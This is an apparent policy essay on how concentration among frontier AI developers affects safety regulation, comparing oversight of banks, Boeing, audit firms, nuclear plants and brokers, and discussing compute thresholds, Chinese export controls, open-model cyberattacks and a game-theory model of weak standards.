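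The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested the balance of power between developers and government. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could cost it business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

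Because the Pentagon depended on Claude, it got six months to phase the model out, but this dependence did not stop the government from punishing Anthropic. Anthropic's rivals had no reason to share its losses, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Having another supplier ready made it much easier for officials to act against Anthropic.

The case suggests that a stronger government does not necessarily mean safer AI. Officials used their power as a customer to make a developer remove restrictions. The concentrated market helped them because they had only a few companies to pressure and could play one against another. The next quarter, Anthropic reported lobbying on defence procurement, and the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline.

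Companies can threaten to withdraw too. In June 2025, after Trump suggested cancelling Elon Musk's government contracts, Musk said SpaceX would start retiring its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He backed down within hours. SpaceX now owns xAI, so Musk controls both a frontier AI developer and a service that NASA could not quickly replace. In 2023, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he took this back within days. The EU passed the Act anyway. Neither threat lasted, probably because leaving would have badly hurt the company that made it.

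Smaller countries are in a weaker position. After American export controls briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the British government began assessing how losing access to the best American models would harm its economy and security, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises. Britain also has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund to build up its own industry, but neither will produce a rival to the leading American models soon. If a British regulator banned an unsafe American model, the country would face much the same losses.

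A government can replace a software supplier in six months, but the growth from AI investment is harder to replace. The Campaign Legal Center says OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so a long suspension could hurt investors and pension savers just before an election.

### Weaker rules, or a different bill?

Regulatory capture can weaken a safety rule, or it can leave the rule just as strong but shift its cost onto someone else. The same company may seek both outcomes, but they need different responses.

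| What a developer might ask for | Effect on safety | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive tests for every developer | Wider coverage | Large developers |
| Exemptions for small developers | Leaves out dangerous models from small companies | Small developers |
| Freedom to choose its own auditor | Weaker checks | Every developer covered |
| A court order before officials can block a model | Slower response to danger | Whichever developer has a risky model |
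| One federal law in place of state laws | Better or worse, depending on which is stricter | Every developer that sells nationwide |

If Google obtains a testing rule that burdens start-ups, customers may pay higher prices, but Google's models still have to pass the tests. Subsidised testing or a higher threshold for testing would fix most of the harm to competition. If Google instead obtains the right to pick a lenient tester, no models become safer, and the harm is harder for outsiders to notice.

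So far, the second problem has been much more common in the United States. New York's RAISE Act is the clearest case. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Leading the Future had opposed the original and accepted the modified version, according to Newsday. The lower fines benefit every large developer and impose no extra cost on smaller rivals. California also moved from a liability bill to a weaker transparency law, although the governor had his own reasons for vetoing the first bill.

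Sacks's fear may still be justified, because the United States has few binding safety rules and they have had little chance to drive out competitors. If Congress creates an approval system and start-ups wait months for a test while the leading developers' models pass quickly, that would be evidence for his view. A law that never makes Anthropic, Google or OpenAI delay or change a model would be evidence of the other kind of capture.

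## What happened to safety oversight in other industries run by a few firms?

Regulators have supervised some concentrated industries well and others badly. American banks took fewer risks when supervisors spent more time overseeing them. The aviation regulator let Boeing check most of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The quality of supervision depended less on the number of firms than on the regulators' powers and staff, and on what firms stood to lose from one another's failures.

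### Closer supervision made banks safer

Supervisors spend the most time on banks that worry them, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by comparing banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, supervises banks through 12 districts whose boundaries date from 1913, and staff in each district concentrate on its largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A bank with $20 billion would therefore get much more attention in St Louis than in New York.

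The economists compared the top banks in each district, roughly the five largest, with banks of similar size and complexity that ranked lower in other districts. Supervisors spent about twice as many hours on the top banks. Between 1991 and 2014, about 1.4 per cent of the top banks' loans were in trouble, compared with 1.9 per cent at the similar banks. That is a difference of $48 million on every $10 billion of loans. The top banks' earnings also fluctuated about 40 per cent less, and the banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The benefits were largest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage.

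The result for bad loans is only weakly significant, and the top banks may have differed in ways the economists could not measure. The study is still good evidence that a regulator can make large firms safer by paying more attention to them. But the supervisors already had the power to demand changes, fine banks and restrict their growth. The study also excludes the very largest banks, because there are no similar banks to compare them with. The largest top bank in the comparison had just under $100 billion in assets.

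Supervisors' attention also achieves little if they do not act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

### Too big to fail, too big to prosecute

A bank is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that lenders expect the government to rescue it. Lenders then charge it less interest, and its managers can take more risk because taxpayers will share the losses. If a bank owes $1 trillion and the expected rescue lowers its interest rate by 0.2 percentage points, it saves $2 billion a year.

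After the 2008 crisis, governments made the largest banks hold more capital and created new powers to wind them up. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2021), an international body of regulators and central banks, found that these reforms had made banks more resilient and reduced their incentive to take excessive risks. But authorities had wound up so few banks that the FSB had to rely on indirect evidence. The economist Martin Hellwig (2021) argued in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* that banks were still too big to fail.

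Credit Suisse's collapse tested the reforms two years later. Swiss authorities had a plan for winding the bank up, but instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it with public support. Shareholders lost most of their money, so the rescue was harsher than many in 2008. But it left Switzerland with one giant bank instead of two, which made the next failure harder to handle.

Size can also protect a bank from prosecutors. In 2012 HSBC admitted failing to stop Mexican drug traffickers from laundering money through it, paid $1.9 billion and avoided a conviction. The next year Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges could hurt the economy. He later said that no bank was too big to jail, and in 2015 JPMorgan Chase, Citicorp, Barclays and RBS pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. All four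 survived, partly because regulators waived some of the restrictions that a conviction normally brings.

### Did protected banks take fewer risks?

The argument that AI developers with fewer rivals will take more care resembles one long debated in banking. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested the idea that competition makes banks reckless by reducing the value of their charters, or licences. A bank with little competition expects years of good profits, which it would lose if it failed.

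Suppose a bank's owners have $50 million at stake and can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $200 million. If the bet fails, the owners lose their $50 million and the deposit insurer pays the other $150 million. The owners gain $25 million on average (half of 100 minus half of 50), so they take the bet, although the owners and the insurer together lose $50 million on average. If the bank's licence is also worth $80 million in future profits, failure costs the owners $130 million. They would then lose $15 million on average, so they refuse the bet.

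Keeley found that American banks took more risk as their charters lost value. But Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence "mixed" and showed that concentration could make banks riskier. A bank with few rivals can charge borrowers more. A business that must pay 10 per cent interest instead of 6 keeps less of the profit from a safe project, so it has more reason to try a risky one, and more of the bank's borrowers may default.

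The strongest causal evidence comes from the nineteenth century, when a new national bank needed twice as much capital in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used this cut-off to compare otherwise similar towns. Where opening a bank was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but banks also took more risk and failed more often. This supports Keeley, although the banks were small and had no federal deposit insurance.

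In *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, De Nicolò studied American banks from 1995 to 2023 and found that those with more valuable franchises held less capital and were more likely to become insolvent. Some of that value came from government guarantees, and a bank that expects a rescue has less reason to fear failure.

Protected profits therefore make a firm careful only if it expects to lose them when something goes wrong. For AI developers this link is weak. The United States doesn't license them, so no regulator there can take a licence away. A developer may also believe that the largest profits will go to whoever builds the most powerful AI first, in which case it could lose as much by being cautious as by having an accident.

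### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to check that aircraft meet its standards. FAA contacts once oversaw these employees individually. Under a programme created in 2005, the FAA could instead delegate the checks to a whole company. Boeing then chose and managed about 1,500 employees who acted for the FAA, and its managers acted as intermediaries between them and the agency's engineers.

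The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the 737 MAX. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, or one for every 33 Boeing representatives, and only six senior engineers.

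Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because they feared that calling it new would bring "greater certification and training impact". One of the representatives who acted for the FAA agreed. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, while federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Four of these representatives knew about the test, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

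In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. The committee concluded that Boeing had captured its regulator. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities found many of the same weaknesses in the FAA's oversight.

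Delegation had not always failed. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But the FAA delegated so much that its engineers no longer understood a critical system. They let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that the company had just made the software more powerful.

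Boeing and Airbus sell most large airliners, but Boeing still felt pressure to compete. It hurried the 737 MAX because Airbus had a more efficient rival, and its managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. With only two main manufacturers, an order that one loses probably goes to the other, which may increase the pressure to cut corners.

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, providing a check that the FAA did not. In 2021, Boeing avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay $2.5 billion in a settlement with American authorities, most of it compensation for airlines. The FAA acted more directly after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, barring Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month until it improved its quality controls.

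Several AI proposals would place outside evaluators in developers' offices. Boeing's case suggests that who hires the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they must report what they find matter more than where they work.

### Four auditors and a reluctant prosecutor

In early 2002, five accounting firms audited nearly all large American companies. That March, prosecutors charged one of them, Arthur Andersen, with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. Clients left within weeks. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had shrunk from about 28,000 American employees to a few hundred.

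The remaining four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audited companies that made about 99 per cent of American public companies' sales. Large companies often have fewer than four firms to choose from, because an auditor may not sell certain kinds of consulting to its own client. If Deloitte audits a company, and EY and PwC sell it that kind of consulting, only KPMG could take over the audit immediately.

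In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax. The government could have prosecuted the firm but feared another collapse like Andersen's, so KPMG instead paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor, and prosecutors charged individual partners and managers. KPMG's size and the lack of alternatives had protected it from the harshest penalty.

Congress ended the accounting profession's self-regulation in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and is funded mostly by public companies rather than auditors. The board still struggled to stay independent of the audit firms. KPMG hired former board staff, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector who specialises in four firms has few other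 employers who need that knowledge, and AI evaluators will have the same problem.

American officials have been less cautious with AI developers so far. They stopped federal agencies from using Anthropic's products and restricted its new models, and customers could turn to other suppliers. Prosecutors would probably be more hesitant to bring a charge that could put one of the five leading developers out of business.

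### Nuclear operators and stockbrokers who police themselves

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO staff and experienced workers from other plants inspect each plant, and INPO rates the results. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that this process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

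Membership in the institute is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed annual meeting where chief executives see all the operators ranked from best to worst. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the institute persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems. Some members resisted during the first five years, and the industry responded by giving the institute more authority, according to slides published by CSIS.

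FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body and the model for the AI companies' planned Standards Authority, has powers based on a 1938 law.

| | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American nuclear utility | More than 3,000 brokerage firms |
| Must firms join? | No | Yes, in most cases, if they deal with the public |
| Regulator behind it | The NRC licenses and inspects plants and can fine operators | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can review its penalties |
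| Cost to members when another fails | One accident can turn the public against the whole industry | A levy that helps compensate the failed firm's customers |
| Role of insurance | Ratings affect premiums | Small |

FINRA can force a firm out of the brokerage business by expelling it, because the law requires firms to be members. But in 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body would have neither mandatory membership nor a regulator backing it unless Congress provided them.

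FINRA also shows that legal force does not guarantee good inspection. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member for decades, and both FINRA and the SEC missed the fraud he ran from the same company. After the fraud emerged, the fund that protects brokers' customers replaced its flat fee of $150 a year with a charge of 0.25 per cent of each member's net revenue. Other brokers therefore paid for Madoff's fraud, but each paid too little to have had much reason to watch him.

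Nuclear operators had much more to fear from one another's mistakes than AI developers do. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they committed to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they recognized that one utility's actions affect all of them. They also had little to lose by sharing their mistakes, because in 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly. A utility in Ohio would not lose customers by telling one in Georgia about a faulty valve. AI developers, however, sell to the same customers, and a detailed account of a safety problem may reveal how a model works.

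The nuclear record is good but has exceptions. Camacho reports that 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so plants recovered part of what they spent on safety. In 2002, however, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC had let the plant postpone the inspection during which they found the hole.

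A regulator may also do less because it trusts the industry's own inspectors. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself. It quoted a warning of about a 50 per cent chance of another severe accident within 20 years, but none occurred. The concern has since returned. Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections and that Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's safety culture. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman wanted the institute in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

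INPO is struggling to recruit newcomers too. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined its supplier programme. An adviser to another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework and that adapting it to smaller reactors raised questions. INPO acknowledges that it developed around large conventional reactors. AI start-ups may object more strongly to a body designed by their largest rivals. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez of Cohere had accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

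### What insurance added

Under the Price-Anderson Act, if a nuclear accident causes more damage than the responsible plant's insurance covers, the owners of all reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $15 billion. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because this arrangement made them one another's insurers. That is doubtful, because the limit was only $5 million per reactor in 1979, when INPO was founded. Fear of new regulation and public opposition was probably a stronger motive. Insurance matters more now, because insurers use INPO's ratings and standards to set premiums, and badly run plants pay more.

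Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with a single specialised insurer ideally owned by the few major developers it covers. It would insure only catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single insurer would not have to compete for customers, which sometimes leads insurers to set prices too low or ignore bad practice. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea.

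With only a few developers, each would have a strong reason to watch the others. If an insurer's five equal members shared a $20 billion loss, each would pay $4 billion, compared with $500 million among forty. But the developer that caused the accident would also pay only $4 billion, so the insurer would have to charge careless members more, make them pay the first part of any loss or refuse to cover them. It would also have to judge the chance of disasters that have never happened, which is much harder than rating a power plant.

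### What worked elsewhere and how AI differs

Oversight of concentrated industries was effective when the regulator could stop unsafe activity, had enough skilled staff of its own to recognise it, and had penalties that officials were willing to use. Bank supervisors could order banks to fix specific problems and the FAA could limit Boeing's production, but the threat to convict an audit firm became much less credible once officials feared the consequences of a conviction. An industry body helped most when its members feared one another's accidents and a regulator could step in if the body failed.

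American AI oversight meets few of these conditions. The government can block some sales through export controls, but it has no general power to order safety repairs, and its testing centre is tiny. Developers share some risk, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But the leading developer stands to gain far more from being first than a nuclear utility could.

AI also changes faster than these industries did. Boeing took almost six years to bring the MAX from launch to approval, and the FAA still missed the problem. Frontier developers release new models every few months. In the 1990s, as finance changed faster, bank supervisors moved from checking a bank's loans about once a year towards judging how well it managed risk. An AI regulator could similarly examine how a developer tests and monitors all its models, and test only the most dangerous ones itself. This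 would work only if inspectors could tell good procedures from well-written documents.

Foreign competition is a smaller obstacle to strict safety rules in aviation and nuclear power than in AI. Airbus cannot sell an aircraft to an American airline without the FAA's approval, so strict American standards apply to it as well as to Boeing. A nuclear plant in China cannot supply power to Ohio. But an American company can download a Chinese open-weight model without any regulator's approval, so delaying American models may lead some customers to switch to Chinese ones.

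AI models are also easier to copy than aircraft. When authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, 387 aircraft stopped flying, and nobody could build another in secret. A government can similarly have an AI model withdrawn while its developer runs the only copies. But if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them, other people can keep using the model even after the government orders the developer to withdraw it.

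## What lies beyond the reach of rules aimed at the largest developers?

Rules aimed at the largest AI developers do not cover many smaller and foreign developers, people who run open-weight models on their own computers, or most firms that use AI. Criminals already use cheap open models to attack companies and governments. If the gains from AI went mainly to a few firms that use it, the regulators of banks, hospitals and other industries would have to do much of the safety work that frontier AI laws now assign to developers.

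### Why a fixed threshold ages

As computing gets cheaper, a threshold of 10^26 operations covers more and more small companies. It also stops covering some capable models, because developers find more efficient ways to train. An equally capable model then needs fewer operations and can eventually slip under the threshold. If a model takes N operations today, the threshold is T and efficiency improves by a factor of h each year, the number of years until a developer can match that model below the threshold is

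t = log(N / T) / log(h).

Suppose a model takes 10^27 operations to train and training efficiency triples every year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has estimated for language models. After 2.1 years, developers could train an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold set at that level would no longer cover it. Distillation can shorten this time.

No single threshold solves both problems. Raising it to 10^27 would spare start-ups but immediately exempt the model in the example. Lowering it to 10^25 would keep equally capable models covered for 4.2 years but would also cover many more small companies.

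Revenue tests have a different weakness. A company that gives its models away may never earn $500 million, however capable those models become. California's SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose sales rose from $400 million to $4 billion in one year would escape the heavier duties throughout that year. Anthropic's revenue recently grew faster than that.

The European Union's AI Act is more flexible, since the European Commission can change the compute threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. But officials first have to know that a small developer's model is dangerous. People who modify other companies' models are even harder to cover. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original, and removing a model's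 safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

### Attacks with open models and resold access

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are software that directs an AI model through the steps of an attack, and security staff built them to test their own systems. The resellers illegally supply access to a developer's API, the connection through which programs use its model.

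The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

AI has mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers still exploit familiar kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Suppose a successful break-in is worth $5,000 to a criminal. If each attempt takes $500 of a skilled hacker's time, attacking pays only when more than one attempt in ten succeeds. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $5, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. A company with slightly neglected security, once not worth attacking, then becomes a profitable target.

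Frontier developers can act against resold access by checking who their customers are and by looking for and closing accounts that many strangers seem to share, and a law could require them to do so. But nobody can cut off an attacker's access to an open-weight model the attacker has already downloaded. Martin does not report how many attacks used each route, so it is unclear how much stricter rules on developers would help.

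The NCSC's finding is good evidence that capable models spread quickly to people no developer supervises. It is weaker evidence about the catastrophes that frontier laws aim to prevent, because the agency said the tools gave attackers only abilities they could already obtain. The attacks are also easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. If a frontier model had a dangerous new ability, open-weight models would probably match it within months. Rules on the largest developers would then give defenders time to prepare, and the benefit would depend on how they used that time.

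### What China's rules would cover

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so Chinese law could in principle cover much of what American and European rules miss, but so far it covers only part of that. China had no national AI law in early November 2026, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Caixin (财新网). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a basic and comprehensive law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

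Standards for the whole life cycle could cover a model during training and internal use, stages that most Western laws barely address. But the promise does not specify which developers would have duties, what those duties would be or who would carry out inspections. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required some providers of AI services to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, but they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

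The government has been more specific about exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but could still sell foreigners access through an API, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The draft would ban exports of some technologies, including AI that generates malicious code.

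According to the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict a model's core technology if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. The table gives the article's reading of how the draft would treat four leading Chinese models.

| Model | Restriction it meets | Are its weights open? | Would the controls limit it? |
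|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | No |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes, in its open version | Not the open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten (1.6 trillion parameters) | Yes | No |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | No | Yes |

The controls don't cover the open models because the notice from 商务部 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce, excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A developer that wants to publish restricted technology for the first time would get an automatic licence, according to the ministry's answers to reporters in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The controls would therefore restrict a company that keeps its model private more than one that lets anyone download it.

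This makes more sense if the main purpose is to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026. The new rules require companies to register before they transfer listed technology to foreign owners, license it for use abroad or pass into foreign control. Registration has been compulsory since 16 October, and the ministry is considering comments on the rest of the draft.

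The ministry also says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting malware generators might help, but it would not stop a criminal from connecting a general-purpose open model to a framework like Artex. The export controls also would not require a Chinese developer to test a model before using it at home.

One part of the draft would age better than American law. Its test is based on the world's top ten models, so it adjusts as the leading models improve, and the ministry has promised to remove outdated technology from its list. But someone has to choose the ranking, and a model that drops to eleventh place because rivals have improved is as dangerous as before.

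### If the gains go to a few users

Strong competition between developers could leave most of AI's value with the firms that use it. Developers would then have less money for lobbying, but also less for safety research, and fines based on their revenue would be smaller. If a few banks, retailers or hospital chains captured most of the value, they would gain economic and political power. Frontier AI laws would not cover these firms unless they trained very large models, so overseeing them would fall to their industry regulators.

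Regulators of organisations that use AI would oversee a few large users that can afford to comply and many small ones that can't. Suppose a health regulator requires any organisation that uses AI for diagnosis to test the model on its own patients, at a cost of $500,000 a year. A chain of 200 hospitals that shares one test pays $2,500 per hospital, while an independent hospital pays the full $500,000. The independent hospital could stop using AI and fall further behind, or ignore the rule and risk being caught. It could also buy a product that a supplier has already tested, which is cheaper and probably safer but makes more hospitals depend on the same few suppliers.

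No study appears to have tested whether a wider productivity gap among AI users makes safety oversight easier or harder. Research on the gap covers productivity, profits and wages, and research on AI oversight mostly covers developers. The nearest evidence is that American banks had fewer bad loans when supervisors spent more time on them. If regulators concentrated on the largest AI users, smaller ones might take more risks, but this is a guess extrapolated from banking.

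### Many firms, one supplier

When many firms depend on the same AI model, a fault in it affects them all at once. Suppose 100 banks use AI to detect fraud, and each model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault each year. If all the banks use the same model, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 have a faulty model in the same year. If 20 banks use each of five models whose faults are unrelated, at least one model will fail in about 23 per cent of years, but all five will fail together only about three times in ten million years. On average, five banks a year have a faulty model in either case, but sharing one model raises the chance of a failure too large for the rest of the system to absorb.

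The assumption that faults are unrelated is optimistic, because developers train on similar data and some distil one another's models. A single software error can spread widely, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. An order to withdraw a model could have a similar effect, as when Anthropic took two models offline for every customer in June 2026.

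Financial regulators have responded by supervising suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets European regulators designate a technology company as critical if many financial firms rely on it and could not easily replace it. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud depends on both Amazon and Anthropic, but only Amazon is on the list.

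European regulators can demand documents from a critical supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover in the previous year, for up to six months. For a company with turnover of $185 million a day, the maximum total would be about $340 million. The recommendations are not binding. If a supplier refuses to follow one, the European regulator in charge of it makes the refusal public. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service.

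Britain has a similar regime. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the supplier, investigate it and restrict what it sells to financial firms. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. A parliamentary committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

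The number of firms that depend on a supplier is a useful alternative to compute for deciding whom to regulate, because it doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper. It would also cover a modest model that thousands of firms had built into their work. But regimes such as DORA protect the continuity of financial services. An inspector under DORA could examine whether a model provider can recover from an outage, but has no mandate to judge whether its next model could help someone make a weapon.

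### How a weak rule on users can backfire

Some people would rather regulate the uses of AI than the models, since the danger depends on what a firm does with a model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this can make products less safe if the standard is too low. Their game has a regulator, a maker that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. They move in this order:

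1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the maker, the specialist or both.
2. The maker and the specialist agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The maker invests in safety, bringing the model to a level b₀, or abandons the project.
4. The specialist raises the level to b₁, or abandons the project.
5. Customers pay for the finished product, and they pay more for a safer one.

In the simplest version, each player's profit is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work, and that cost rises with the square of the improvement. If revenue equals b₁ and the players split it equally, their profits are

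maker: b₁/2 − b₀²
specialist: b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)².

With no rule, each player adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as it earns. The maker brings the model to a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the maker can do nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist complies because it still makes a tiny profit, and the product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than it would have been without the standard.

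The table applies the same formulas to other standards.

| Minimum for maker | Minimum for specialist | Maker's level | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

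In this example, a standard that applies only to the specialist lowers safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.50. A standard below 0.375 has no effect, because the maker earns more by investing as before. A stricter standard raises safety, but the maker does only as much as it must to keep the specialist in business, and so takes all the profit.

Minimum safety requirements for both players work best. Each would gain if both did more on safety, but without a rule the specialist, which moves last, would do less than it had promised. Regulation binds both players to do their part, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for rules.

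Laufer and colleagues prove that, when costs take this form, a weak standard for the specialist alone can backfire however the maker and the specialist share the revenue. The range of harmful standards is wider when the maker gets a larger share. A maker with few rivals can presumably bargain for more of the revenue, so concentration may widen that range.

This is a theorem about a simplified market, and nobody has tested it on real companies. It reduces safety to a single score, which leaves out the difference between a model that gives bad medical advice and one that helps hackers. It assumes that the regulator can measure that score, that everyone obeys, and that a single maker can cut its safety work for hospitals without losing other customers. A maker that sells the same model to banks, schools and hospitals would have less reason to cut back when one industry has a weak rule. Even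 so, a sector regulator should check what a model's maker already does before setting a standard for its users.

### When insurers could police users and makers

Insurers could reach some of the firms that regulators miss, because they deal with customers one by one and can charge careless ones more. But insurance also makes people less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect its customers' operations, require precautions and refuse claims from customers who ignored them.

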